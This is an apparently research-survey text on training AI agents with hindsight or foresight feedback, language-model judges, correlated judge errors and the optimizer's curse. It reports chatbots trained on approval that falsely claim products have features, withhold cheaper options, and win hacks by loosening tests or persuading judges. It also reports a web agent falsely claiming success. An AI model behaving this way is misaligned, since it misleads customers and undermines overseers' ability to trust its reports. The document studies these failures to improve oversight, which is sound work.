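The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small language models. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and the rater, and in the main experiments it was also the simulator. Training took four steps:

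1. The simulated customer talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. In the hindsight version, the customer then decides what to buy, if anything, and the simulator reveals how the purchase turned out. The immediate version skips this step.
3. The rater picks the store with the more satisfactory service.
4. The chatbot trains on 10,000 of these choices. It can use PPO with a learned reward model, or DPO (direct preference optimization), which learns from the choices without a separate reward model.

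Most of the tests used partial hindsight, in which the customer learns only some of the facts, such as whether the purchased item meets the requirement. With oracle hindsight, the customer learns all of them.

### Better ratings, worse purchases

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B in the shop, with ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Feedback | Rating | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
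| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

Under immediate feedback, ratings rose during training while utility fell. Average utility was −0.71, and since no purchase is worth less than −1, at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their requirement. Under the rating instructions, customers could give the top mark only for clear and accurate information, but they couldn't check accuracy. Hindsight training raised utility above zero, and Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in the restaurant and course settings.

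The damage was worse under PPO than under DPO. PPO keeps generating new answers and reinforcing the ones that score well, which may give it more chances to find convincing falsehoods.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on the same shopping task, measured the falsehoods directly. The study controlled the information given to Llama-3-8B about the cheapest item and recorded how often its responses included the claim that the item had the feature the customer wanted.

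| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training on immediate satisfaction, the chatbot usually claimed that the item had the feature, even when it had information that the item lacked it. To estimate the model's beliefs, the team asked it multiple-choice questions and measured the probabilities it gave each answer. These estimates changed much less than its claims, so the model could still identify the facts but had mostly stopped reporting them.

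### The test with people

Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people to shop in ten of the test scenarios. In each scenario, ten people used a Llama-3-8B chatbot trained on immediate feedback and ten used one trained with partial hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features or prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

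| | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so people could not tell the chatbots apart until they saw the results. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a person's first rating did not correlate significantly with the utility of their purchase.

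The differences are large, but the study is narrow. The chatbots' replies were written in advance for ten scenarios, so many of the 200 participants reacted to the same few conversations. Participants also spent no money of their own and learned the outcome within minutes. The study shows that people rate a chatbot lower once they find out that it misled them, which is a much easier test than whether they would still be glad of its advice after a year.

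Other teams have found similar harm from training on immediate approval. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports that language models can become misaligned when developers optimize them for market success, such as sales, votes or online engagement. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes misaligned behaviour in models that were rewarded only for persuading and were not told to misbehave. These results support the diagnosis, but neither team repeated the shopping test, and no independent team appears to have replicated the benefit of simulated hindsight.

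### What the customer never finds out

One of the chatbots, trained with partial hindsight, learned to exploit a weakness in that method. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but couldn't see the prices. Options A and B both had adjustable racks and cost $950 and $770, respectively. Option C's description didn't specify whether it had them. The chatbot claimed that A was the only suitable option, and the customer bought it.

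The utility of this purchase is 770 / 950 = 0.81, so the false claim lowered the customer's utility by 0.19. But partial hindsight reveals only that A has adjustable racks, and the customer is satisfied. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information and acknowledge that partial hindsight might still encourage deception about price. Oracle hindsight would reveal the cheaper machine, though real customers seldom learn that much.

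### Why an imperfect simulator can still help

Simulated outcomes are also forecasts, and the simulator will make mistakes. Liang and colleagues argue that these are less dangerous than the customer's mistakes because the chatbot cannot influence them. If the simulator never reads the conversation, nothing the chatbot says can make it predict a better outcome for a particular television. The chatbot therefore has no incentive to distort the simulated facts, even when the same language model serves as both chatbot and simulator.

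Suppose the simulator is wrong at random 20% of the time about whether a television meets the requirement. A false sale then scores 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an honest refusal. The refusal scores higher on average as long as the simulator is wrong less than half the time. In one test, Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the large simulator, but PPO training with it still reached a utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 with the large one.

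The argument assumes, among other things, that the simulator's errors are not systematic. Keeping the simulator separate from the chatbot removes the incentive to create errors, but not the incentive to exploit existing ones. For example, if the simulator always takes "Ultra HD" to mean 8K, the chatbot cannot make this error worse, but it can learn to sell 4K Ultra HD sets to every customer who needs 8K.

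The formulas also treat the customer's preferences as fixed, but a chatbot could change them by persuading the customer that nobody can see the difference between 4K and 8K. The customer then buys a 4K set and learns that it is 4K, but remembers the conversation and gives a good rating anyway, even though the purchase is still worth −1 by the measure above.

The theorem in the paper deals with a different imperfection, which is hindsight that stops too early. If rewards always lie between a lowest and a highest value, ignoring everything after N steps changes the difference in utility between two chatbots by at most

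γᴺ⁺¹ × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 9 at N = 0 and falls below 0.1 at N = 43. The theorem assumes that the evaluator sees accurate results for those N steps, so it does not cover simulator errors.

People are much harder to simulate than a television's resolution. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes simulated users for training conversational agents, tested against a panel of nine other simulators. According to its limitations section, simulators built on different model families may share biases, nobody has tested whether the training carries over to real users, and a simulator with realistic replies may still get outcomes wrong. *Verifiable Self-Evolution for Open-Ended Dialogue Skills via Future-Feedback Prediction* (2026) instead trains a predictor of the user's next feedback on records of real conversations. The predictor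 was 75% accurate on those records, but it may become less accurate once the chatbot starts giving different answers. Because it predicts only the next reaction, it could also learn to predict good feedback for a convincing lie.

When an outcome takes a long time to appear, there may be no observed result to compare a simulation with. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for people's well-being, points out that changes in well-being are delayed and hard to observe at scale, so developers train on substitutes such as engagement.

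### The objection from Farquhar and colleagues

In the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA does not solve the chatbot's problem, because a lie that wins approval in one answer is a single-step hack. But they object to RLHS because rewards based on outcomes, even simulated ones, can bring back multi-step hacks, as the frozen model's decisions did in the loan experiment.

They would keep foresight feedback and improve the forecaster using scalable oversight, meaning methods that help overseers tell good behaviour from bad. They also advise designers to limit each step to what the overseer can evaluate accurately. They think this combination will be safer for future systems with superhuman abilities, but they did not test it on a misleading adviser.

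In the shop, one simple way to help the overseer could be to show the rater the product descriptions. The rater would then recognize the false claim about 8K before anyone bought anything. Liang and colleagues did not test this. Their immediate rater had neither the descriptions nor the outcome, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of hindsight from the benefit of knowing the facts.

Developers can also limit the damage without giving the rater new information. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows theoretically that training increases sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when they are wrong, if sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring ones. Suppose 20% of a model's answers endorse a user's mistake, but 50% of its top-scoring answers do. Training that favours top scores will push the rate above 20%. The paper proposes finding the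 policy closest to the ordinary result of RLHF that is no more sycophantic than the original model. This requires a way to recognize sycophantic answers, and it only prevents sycophancy from increasing.

Product descriptions don't help when nobody knows the relevant facts in advance. A rater can check whether a course offers a certificate but may not know whether a particular student will finish it. A good simulator might be able to predict that. Liang and colleagues expect their method to improve as AI systems get better at predicting the world. Farquhar and colleagues expect outcome-based feedback to become more dangerous as agents become more capable, because the agents will find more ways to produce results that only look good. Both could be right, since a better simulator makes forecasts more accurate without fixing a mistaken idea of what counts as a good result.

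### Which error is worse

The better choice depends on what the agent can influence.

| Task | Can the agent win approval by misleading a rater who sees no outcome? | Can a bad result look good afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a television | Yes, if the rater relies on the agent for facts | Hardly, if the requirement is fixed |
| Deciding on loans | There is little to gain, since a coded summary earns no more than a plain one | Yes, because the data reward the use of nationality |
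| Fixing a bug | Less easily, if the rater can read the code | Yes, if the agent can loosen the tests |
| Advising on personal problems | Yes | Yes, if the user comes to depend on the agent |

Hindsight suits the first task, and foresight suits the loan and coding tasks. Personal advice is the hardest case because both kinds of feedback can fail in the same way. For example, a person who has become dependent on a chatbot may praise it both now and a year later.

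Ratings made in hindsight also depend on luck. Suppose a financial adviser can recommend a fund that always gains 5%, or one that gains 12% nine times in ten and otherwise loses 60%. The risky fund gains only 4.8% on average, but a rater who sees one simulated result for each will prefer it in nine comparisons out of ten. A competent forecaster would take the possible loss into account every time. Showing raters many simulated results would reduce this problem, though it would take more work.

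### Keeping the simulator apart

The objection still applies to Liang and colleagues' simulator, even though it is separate from the conversation. The chatbot's words affect what the customer buys, the purchase determines the simulated outcome, and the outcome affects the rating. Without this path, the chatbot would get no credit for good advice. But the hack in the loan experiment took a similar path, through the decision of a frozen model that was also separate from the agent.

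A simulator could address both concerns better if it ran before the agent acted. In the shop, it would estimate how well each option would suit the customer, without reading any conversation. The overseer would use these estimates to rate the advice and would not see what the customer bought. The chatbot could then influence neither the estimates nor any later event that counted towards its reward. The overseer would also know about the cheaper dishwasher and could lower the chatbot's rating for claiming that only the $950 one was suitable.

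*Future-as-Label* (2026) describes one way to train such a forecaster on real events. The model receives only information from before a cut-off date, predicts whether something will happen by a later date, and gets a reward based on what happened. If the agent had no part in those events, it could not have planted a hack in the forecaster's training data.

Nobody seems to have tried this combination, and it would suit only some tasks. A shop has a short list of options that a simulator can examine in advance. But a coding or research agent can propose steps that nobody has listed, so a simulator would have to start from the agent's proposal to estimate where those steps lead. Later events would then affect the reward again. The simulator would also have to predict facts that the overseer cares about, such as whether a program works on a customer's machine. If it predicted only the final test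 score, its predictions would favor loosening the tests, as a prediction market's might.

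## Language models as judges of agents' steps

Running a simulator or asking a person at every step of a long task is slow and expensive. A general language model is cheaper and needs no special training. A designer can describe the task and the proposed action in a prompt and ask how much the action will help. The model's answer is an AI-generated foresight reward. In Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments, the judge and agent were both Gemini models, and closely related models tend to make the same mistakes.

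### What the judge sees and returns

A web agent works in a browser, for example to find a product or change a setting. Kim, Chae and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Shepherd*, published the prompts they used to have general models such as GPT-4o score a web agent's steps. For each step, the judge receives:

- the user's instruction
- the steps taken so far
- the current page, as an address, a text outline and, in some tests, a screenshot
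- the agent's reasoning and the action it proposes

The judge writes an explanation, then rates the step from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (very helpful). It does not see what the action leads to, so the rating is a forecast.

The wording of the scale limits how far-sighted that forecast can be. Under these instructions, a preparatory step that makes no immediate progress gets a 3, however much it will help later. In the earlier bug-fixing example, the script that reproduces the bug is such a step. Suppose the judge gives the script a 3 and the patch a 2, and the designer divides ratings by 5 to get forecasts. The patch then earns 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and the script 0 + 0.6 = 0.6, so the agent learns to guess at a patch before reproducing the bug. A better prompt would ask how much the step improves the agent's chances of finishing the task and tell the judge to give credit for preparation.

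Some similar prompts produce hindsight feedback instead. In *AJ-Bench* (2026), the judge receives a whole trajectory, the record of what an agent saw and did, and rates whether the agent completed the task. In *SWE-Replay* (2026), a coding agent's own model rates a single intermediate step from 0 to 1, but the prompt contains the full trajectory, including what happened after that step.

*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) describes a judge that evaluates software agents' unfinished work. The judge receives the task and a condensed record of recent actions and results, and its criteria change with each phase. While the agent is looking for a bug, the judge checks whether each step narrows down the location. During editing, it checks whether the agent has enough evidence or is guessing. In the last phase, it checks whether the agent is verifying the fix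 or declaring success too early.

### From answers to forecasts

A model may rate the same step differently each time, so Kim, Chae and colleagues sampled five answers and averaged them. They also tried giving the judge a checklist of subgoals to mark "Yes", "In Progress" or "No". The score is then the average over all subgoals of

P(Yes) + 0.5 × P(In Progress),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. If the model gives 60% to "Yes" and 30% to "In Progress", the subgoal scores 0.75. Another action might get 90% for "Yes" and score at least 0.9. Reading only the most likely answer would give both actions a 1 and lose the difference.

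To compare these methods, the team built a test of 776 steps, each with an expert's action and four worse ones. A judge gets a step right if it scores the expert's action highest. The table shows results for their own scorer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for the purpose.

| Method | Steps right | Tasks with every step right |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 67.4% | 14.8% |
| One answer, using probabilities | 79.2% | 48.2% |
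| Five answers, averaged | 82.9% | 51.6% |
| Five answers, using probabilities | 86.1% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement is available from a single answer if the designer can read the probabilities, which some commercial models do not reveal.

As in Camera Dropbox, the scale of the forecasts can change the agent's choice. Suppose a judge with a better prompt rates the script 4 and the patch 2. The script comes out ahead, 0.8 to 0.7, if the designer divides the ratings by 5, but the patch comes out ahead, 0.5 to 0.4, if the designer divides by 10. The designer could choose the conversion by measuring how much reward followed steps with each rating. It would be safer to measure this on audited runs, because successful hacks would otherwise raise the forecasts, as they do with scorers trained on outcomes.

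### Judging finished runs

Most research on language-model judges concerns finished runs, where the judge has to recognize success rather than predict it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges against expert labels for 1,302 trajectories from web agents built on four language models. The experts recorded whether each agent had succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself.

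No judge had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the runs that each judge marked as successful had failed. The best, a GPT-4o judge, recognized 83% of the real successes. The benchmarks' own fixed rules had a higher precision of 84% but recognized only 56% of the successes, partly because they were too strict. For example, they rejected a correct answer written as a full sentence.

The judges were much worse at identifying side effects. One based on GPT-4o-mini caught 71% of the runs in which experts saw unnecessary actions that could cause harm, but only about 7% of its warnings were correct. A designer who penalized an agent for every warning would mostly punish harmless behaviour.

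Some errors occurred because the judge trusted the agent's account of its own work. In one run, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then claimed in its reasoning that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and marked the run as successful.

A program can avoid this error if it can inspect the result directly. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a language-model judge with a hand-written checking program on 120 tasks in which agents used ordinary software. The judge agreed with people on 95 tasks, and the program agreed with them on 113. The program read the application's state directly, while the judge had to infer it from partial evidence.

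### Forecasting from the middle of a task

Kim, Chae and colleagues' test is closer to what a foresight reward requires, because the judge compares five actions before seeing their results. For each judge, given only text, the table shows the lowest and highest share of steps it got right across four sets of tasks. Choosing at random would be right 20% of the time.

| Judge | No checklist | With a reference checklist |
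|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6–16% | 39–43% |
| GPT-4o | 26–38% | 47–54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 20–32% | 30–41% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not reported | 35–42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not reported | 28–36% |
| Web-Shepherd, 8B | Not reported | 80–96% |

Without a checklist, GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance, perhaps because it gave several actions the same score. The reference checklists helped a lot, but a judge would not normally have one for a new task. When GPT-4o wrote its own checklists, it got only 32–39% of steps right.

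The specialized scorer did far better, probably partly because its training data, like the test, compared an expert's action with rejected ones. The test may also be somewhat unfair to every judge, since an action the expert did not choose can still be useful, although the team filtered out the cases it found. The general models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are probably better. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues conclude that general models judge better as their reasoning improves, especially in mathematics and coding.

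The specialized scorer still had difficulty judging some steps. In one case, it gave a low score to scrolling down a page, even though this would have revealed the button the agent needed. In another, it predicted a section of the website that did not exist.

Researchers are extending step-level tests to other kinds of agents. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) provides human labels for how effective each step is when agents use tools. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), the judge identifies which subgoal each step of a computer task serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step advances or completes it. The last judgment describes progress already made, so it can miss the value of preparation, as the 1-to-5 scale can.

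### Acting on the scores

A judge that often ranks actions wrongly can make an agent worse. On 165 web tasks, Kim, Chae and colleagues had agents propose up to five actions at each step and carry out the one the judge scored highest.

| Agent | Judge | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | None | 23.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, no checklist | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, with checklist | 24.2% |
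| GPT-4o-mini | Web-Shepherd, 8B | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o | None | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | 26.7% |
| GPT-4o | Web-Shepherd, 8B | 39.4% |

The GPT-4o agent completed eight fewer tasks with the weaker general model as its judge than with no judge. This experiment used the judge's scores only to choose actions. The team left training with those scores for future work because of the cost.

Some evidence about training comes from software agents, though they were not trained on a general model's step forecasts. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a model trained to score software agents' work without running tests. Agents trained by reinforcement learning with its scores solved 3 percentage points more tasks on the first attempt than agents trained on test results alone. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the agent's own model compares several of its attempts at a task, and the result adjusts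 the reward from the tests. The adjustment is bounded so that every attempt that passes the tests earns more than every attempt that fails. This prevents a failed attempt from earning more than a passing one by flattering the judge, but it also means the judge cannot rank a program below the failures when it passes only because the agent loosened the tests.

Farquhar and colleagues provide the clearest examples so far of training on a general model's scores for single steps, but they did not ask their judges to compare plans. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on benchmarks for judges may not predict a judge's usefulness in search or training.

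### Do models make the same mistakes?

If an agent and its judge misunderstand a task in the same way, the agent will propose a bad step and the judge will approve it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used existing results on multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
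|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

Models agreed more often if they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with each other, even across companies.

The researchers then made one model the judge and used its answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially related models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, since their right answers counted as wrong on any question the judge had answered incorrectly.

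Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a more refined measure of similarity. Two good models agree often just because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3), so they would agree 65.3% of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, their similarity is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. Models with independent errors score 0. The full measure uses the probabilities the models give to each option, so it also reflects differences in confidence.

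Nine judge models then marked free-form answers from other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Accuracy explains part of this, because more accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble a good judge more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although on the multiple-choice version the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

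Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, stronger judges will catch more errors overall but may share more of the errors that remain.

Both studies used questions with known answers, which are much simpler than an agent's steps. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern in the grading of written work and conversations. On six of the seven datasets with ordered scores, language-model judges gave the same wrong grade as another model 19 to 34 percentage points more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

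### When agent and judge are the same model

Tests of whether judges favour their own model's work have given mixed results. Lù and colleagues did not set out to test this, but their data allow one comparison. On WebArena, one of their sets of web tasks, the GPT-4o judge overstated the GPT-4o agent's success rate by 7.7 percentage points, the Claude agent's by 9.0 and the Qwen agent's by 19.3, so it showed no sign of favouring its own model on those tasks.

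*aipsy-judge* (2026) had three models rate conversations for psychological safety. Gemini gave its own replies an average of 4.14, while GPT-5 and Claude gave the same replies 3.16. The paper attributes this gap to favouritism, but general leniency may explain most of it, because Gemini's average over all the conversations (4.56) was also about 0.7 above the average of the other two judges. GPT-5 and Claude each rated their own replies slightly lower than the other judges did.

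A judge that favours its own model by adding a point to everything the model writes does no harm to a myopic agent, because the extra point cancels when training compares the agent's actions. A blind spot that the judge shares with the agent is a different problem, because it raises the scores of particular bad actions, and average ratings can hide it.

### How a good average hides a blind spot

Suppose a judge misses 5% of ordinary bad steps but 55% of a second kind, which its base model fails to recognize. Developers test the judge on bad steps from many agents, and only a tenth of those steps are of the second kind. The agent in training shares the judge's base model, so it too can recognize ordinary mistakes and seldom makes them. Most of its bad steps are therefore of the second kind.

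| Source of the bad steps | Ordinary | Shared blind spot | Missed by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test with many agents | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Sibling agent | 20% | 80% | 45% |

The judge misses 10% in the test (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55%) and 45% for its sibling (0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 55%).

Overall accuracy barely changes. If nine steps in ten are good, and the judge correctly accepts 95% of the good ones, its accuracy is 94.5% in the test and 91% for the sibling. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how often a judge accepts errors made by the agent it is judging.

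### Why training widens the gap

The judge's scores discourage the mistakes it recognizes but not the ones it misses, so its miss rate rises as training goes on. The formula for the best policy from the section on step scorers gives an idea of the size of this effect. It multiplies the original probability of each action by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. A smaller β means stronger training. Suppose the judge scores good steps at 0.8, mistakes it recognizes at 0.1 and mistakes it misses at 0.9, because the missed mistakes look slightly better than honest work.

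| | Before training | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good steps | 90% | 91.5% | 70.9% |
| Visible mistakes | 5% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |
| Blind-spot mistakes | 5% | 8.4% | 29.1% |
| Share of mistakes that the judge misses | 50% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Mild training lowers the total mistake rate slightly, from 10% to 8.5%. Strong training makes the agent much worse, but the judge detects almost none of its mistakes. If the judge scored blind-spot mistakes the same as good steps, these mistakes would not become so common, but they would still make up almost all of the remaining mistakes.

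Retraining the judge alongside the agent may not correct this. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that when agents and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up with shared blind spots instead of removing them.

Some evidence suggests that judges have more trouble with better agents, even without such training. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had unchanging judges assess bug fixes from 35 versions of a coding agent and compared their verdicts with automated test results. The more capable the version, the more often the judges accepted fixes that had failed the tests. A follow-up with eight versions of another agent found the same pattern, with an average rank correlation of 0.94 between capability and false acceptance. Failed fixes from a better agent may be more convincing. But automated tests also reject some correct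 fixes, and a better agent may write more of these, so some of the judges' apparent errors could be errors in the tests. Li notes that humans have not yet independently reviewed the fixes.

### Why copies of one judge do not help

Repeated sampling reduces random errors, which is why averaging five answers helped the specialized web scorer, but it makes systematic errors worse. Suppose five copies of a judge vote independently on a bad step and the majority decides. If each copy has a 10% chance of missing the problem, the majority misses it 0.9% of the time. But if the step falls in a blind spot and each copy has a 90% chance of missing the problem, the majority misses it 99.1% of the time.

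A vote among different models can fail in a similar way. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting provided no way to tell which model was right.

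### Judges from other families

Choosing a judge from another company reduces the overlap but doesn't eliminate it. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' statistical model of the Hugging Face results, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer about 54% of the time if they shared a company and architecture, and about 40% of the time if they shared neither. The rate expected by chance is 13%, so changing both removed only about a third of the excess.

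A judge can also be independent of the agent by reading different evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of systems that approve agents' actions, where every reliable way of fooling the judge relied on evidence it shared with the agent. If a coding agent makes a mistake because its manual is outdated, a judge that uses another company's model will probably approve the mistake if it reads the same manual. A copy of the agent's own model might catch the mistake by reading the current source code. Giving the judge extra evidence is compatible with MONA as long as that evidence existed before the action.

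The reward also depends on how the designer combines the judges' scores. If two judges give a bad step 0.9 and a third gives it 0.1, the average is 0.63, which may still be enough to reward the step. *aipsy-judge* objects to averaging for this reason, since a judge that misses failures weakens the verdict of those that see them. Taking the lowest score would give 0.1, but it would also let any one judge block a good step. If three judges each wrongly reject 10% of good steps independently, together they block 27%. The agent would then lose many useful plans because a single judge failed to understand them.

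### Human spot checks

People can look for a judge's blind spots by reviewing a random sample of the steps it approved. If 5% of approved steps are bad, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.5% are bad, the chance falls to 26%, and raising it to 95% takes a sample of about 600. So if reviewers can recognize bad steps, spot checks are good at finding common problems, the ones that training reinforces most.

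The sample used to measure the judge's error rates has to come from the current agent. Suppose half of an agent's fixes are good, and a judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones, or 60% overall. A designer can recover the true share of good fixes by subtracting 30% from the overall acceptance rate and dividing by 0.6, the difference between the judge's two rates. The next version of the agent also writes good fixes half the time, but its bad ones are more convincing and the judge accepts 42% of them. The judge now accepts 66% of all fixes, and the old correction gives (0.66 − 0.30) / 0.6 = 60%, which is ten points too high. The raw acceptance rates would have shown a false improvement of only six points between the versions.

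Li found that this happens in practice. Correcting with the previous version's error rates increased the error in comparisons between coding agents from 3.8 to 19.5 points. The judges also did little to reduce the need for human labels. With 80 labelled tasks, adding a judge's verdicts narrowed the uncertainty range for a comparison by only 5%.

### Weaker judges

A designer may prefer a smaller or older model as judge because people know its faults better. Its mistakes are also likely to differ more from those of a strong agent. Goel and colleagues found some support for this when they trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the 79.2% of the models that supervised them. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes were less similar.

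These supervisors were "weak" only in size, since special training had made them more accurate than the larger models were at the start. They also labelled answers to short questions rather than forecasting the results of actions. In the web experiment, a GPT-4o agent did worse when judged by GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training. Even if a weak judge doesn't share the agent's blind spots, it may fail to identify why a good step is good. It seems more useful for vetoing suspicious steps than as the only source of the forecast.

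### Asking for reasons

A judge can score steps better if it has to write an explanation first. Kim, Chae and colleagues trained a version of their scorer that did not write feedback before scoring, and it did substantially worse. Human reviewers can also check the explanations.

However, the score does not always follow from the explanation. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested judges that can investigate an agent's work for themselves, and gave some of them a cue suggesting a particular verdict. When the cue changed the verdict, the judge had most often investigated and written the correct conclusion, then given the verdict the cue suggested anyway. In other cases, it invented evidence or stopped investigating as soon as it found something that fitted the cue.

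The agent's own reasons can act as such a cue. A judge may need them to understand a step whose purpose is not obvious, but they also misled judges in Lù and colleagues' trajectories. Li tested the effect more directly by randomly showing or hiding the coding agent's final message. Showing the message did not measurably increase false acceptance, perhaps because the judges could read the code. A web agent's judge often has less evidence for checking the agent's claims.

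Designers could use the same experiment as a safeguard during training. The judge would score each step twice, once with the agent's reasons and once without, and people would review the steps where the reasons raised the score most. Some of these would be good steps that needed explaining, and others would be bad steps that were persuasively explained. This check would miss mistakes that look right to the judge even without an explanation, so people would also need to review a random sample of the other approved steps.

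## Choosing the highest forecast, from Atari games to reward models

A judge with no blind spots still makes random errors, and these matter more once an agent chooses among several scored steps. The step with the highest forecast is often good, but it is also often one the judge happened to overrate. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect some disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. Economists already knew of a related effect in auctions, the winner's curse, in which the bidder who most overestimates the prize tends to win it.

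### The size of the curse

Suppose an overseer scores several actions that all have the same true value. The errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Each forecast is right on average, but the highest one is too high:

| Number of actions | Average error of the highest forecast |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 3 | 0.85σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 100 | 2.51σ |

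If σ is 0.1, the best-looking of 100 equally good steps scores about 0.25 too high.

The figure for two actions is easy to derive. Let the errors be e₁ and e₂. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half the distance between them:

max(e₁, e₂) = (e₁ + e₂)/2 + |e₁ − e₂|/2.

1. The first term is zero on average.
2. The difference e₁ − e₂ also follows a bell curve. Its variance is σ² + σ², so its standard deviation is √2 × σ.
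3. A bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s has an average distance from zero of s × √(2/π). The average of |e₁ − e₂| is therefore 2σ/√π.
4. Half of this is σ/√π, or about 0.56σ.

The curse is weaker when the actions really differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a *Correction to* the paper, gave these figures for three options with evenly spaced true values, in units of σ:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
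|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

A simulation error had led them to report only 0.22 for a gap of 1 in the original paper.

The overestimate is largest when the options are equally good and the choice doesn't matter. If two actions differ in value by σ, the overseer ranks the worse one first 24% of the time, so the average loss is 0.24σ, which is about the maximum for two actions.

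### Overestimated values in Atari games

In Q-learning, overestimates can build up from one step to the next. The algorithm moves its estimate for each action towards

r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′),

where the last term is the highest estimate among the actions available in the next state. That estimate tends to be too high, so the target is too high as well. The inflated value then enters the targets for earlier states.

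Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of this effect. If errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −ε and ε, and all n actions are equally good, a single update overestimates by an average of

γ × ε × (n − 1)/(n + 1).

With five actions, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this is 0.06. Under pessimistic assumptions, they found that a task with five actions per state, 60 steps and a final reward of 1 would require errors below about 0.0094. They also trained a simulated robot to reach a goal around an obstacle, and learning failed completely at γ = 0.98. With one type of neural network, the estimates were often too high by 10 or more, even though the largest possible reward was 1.

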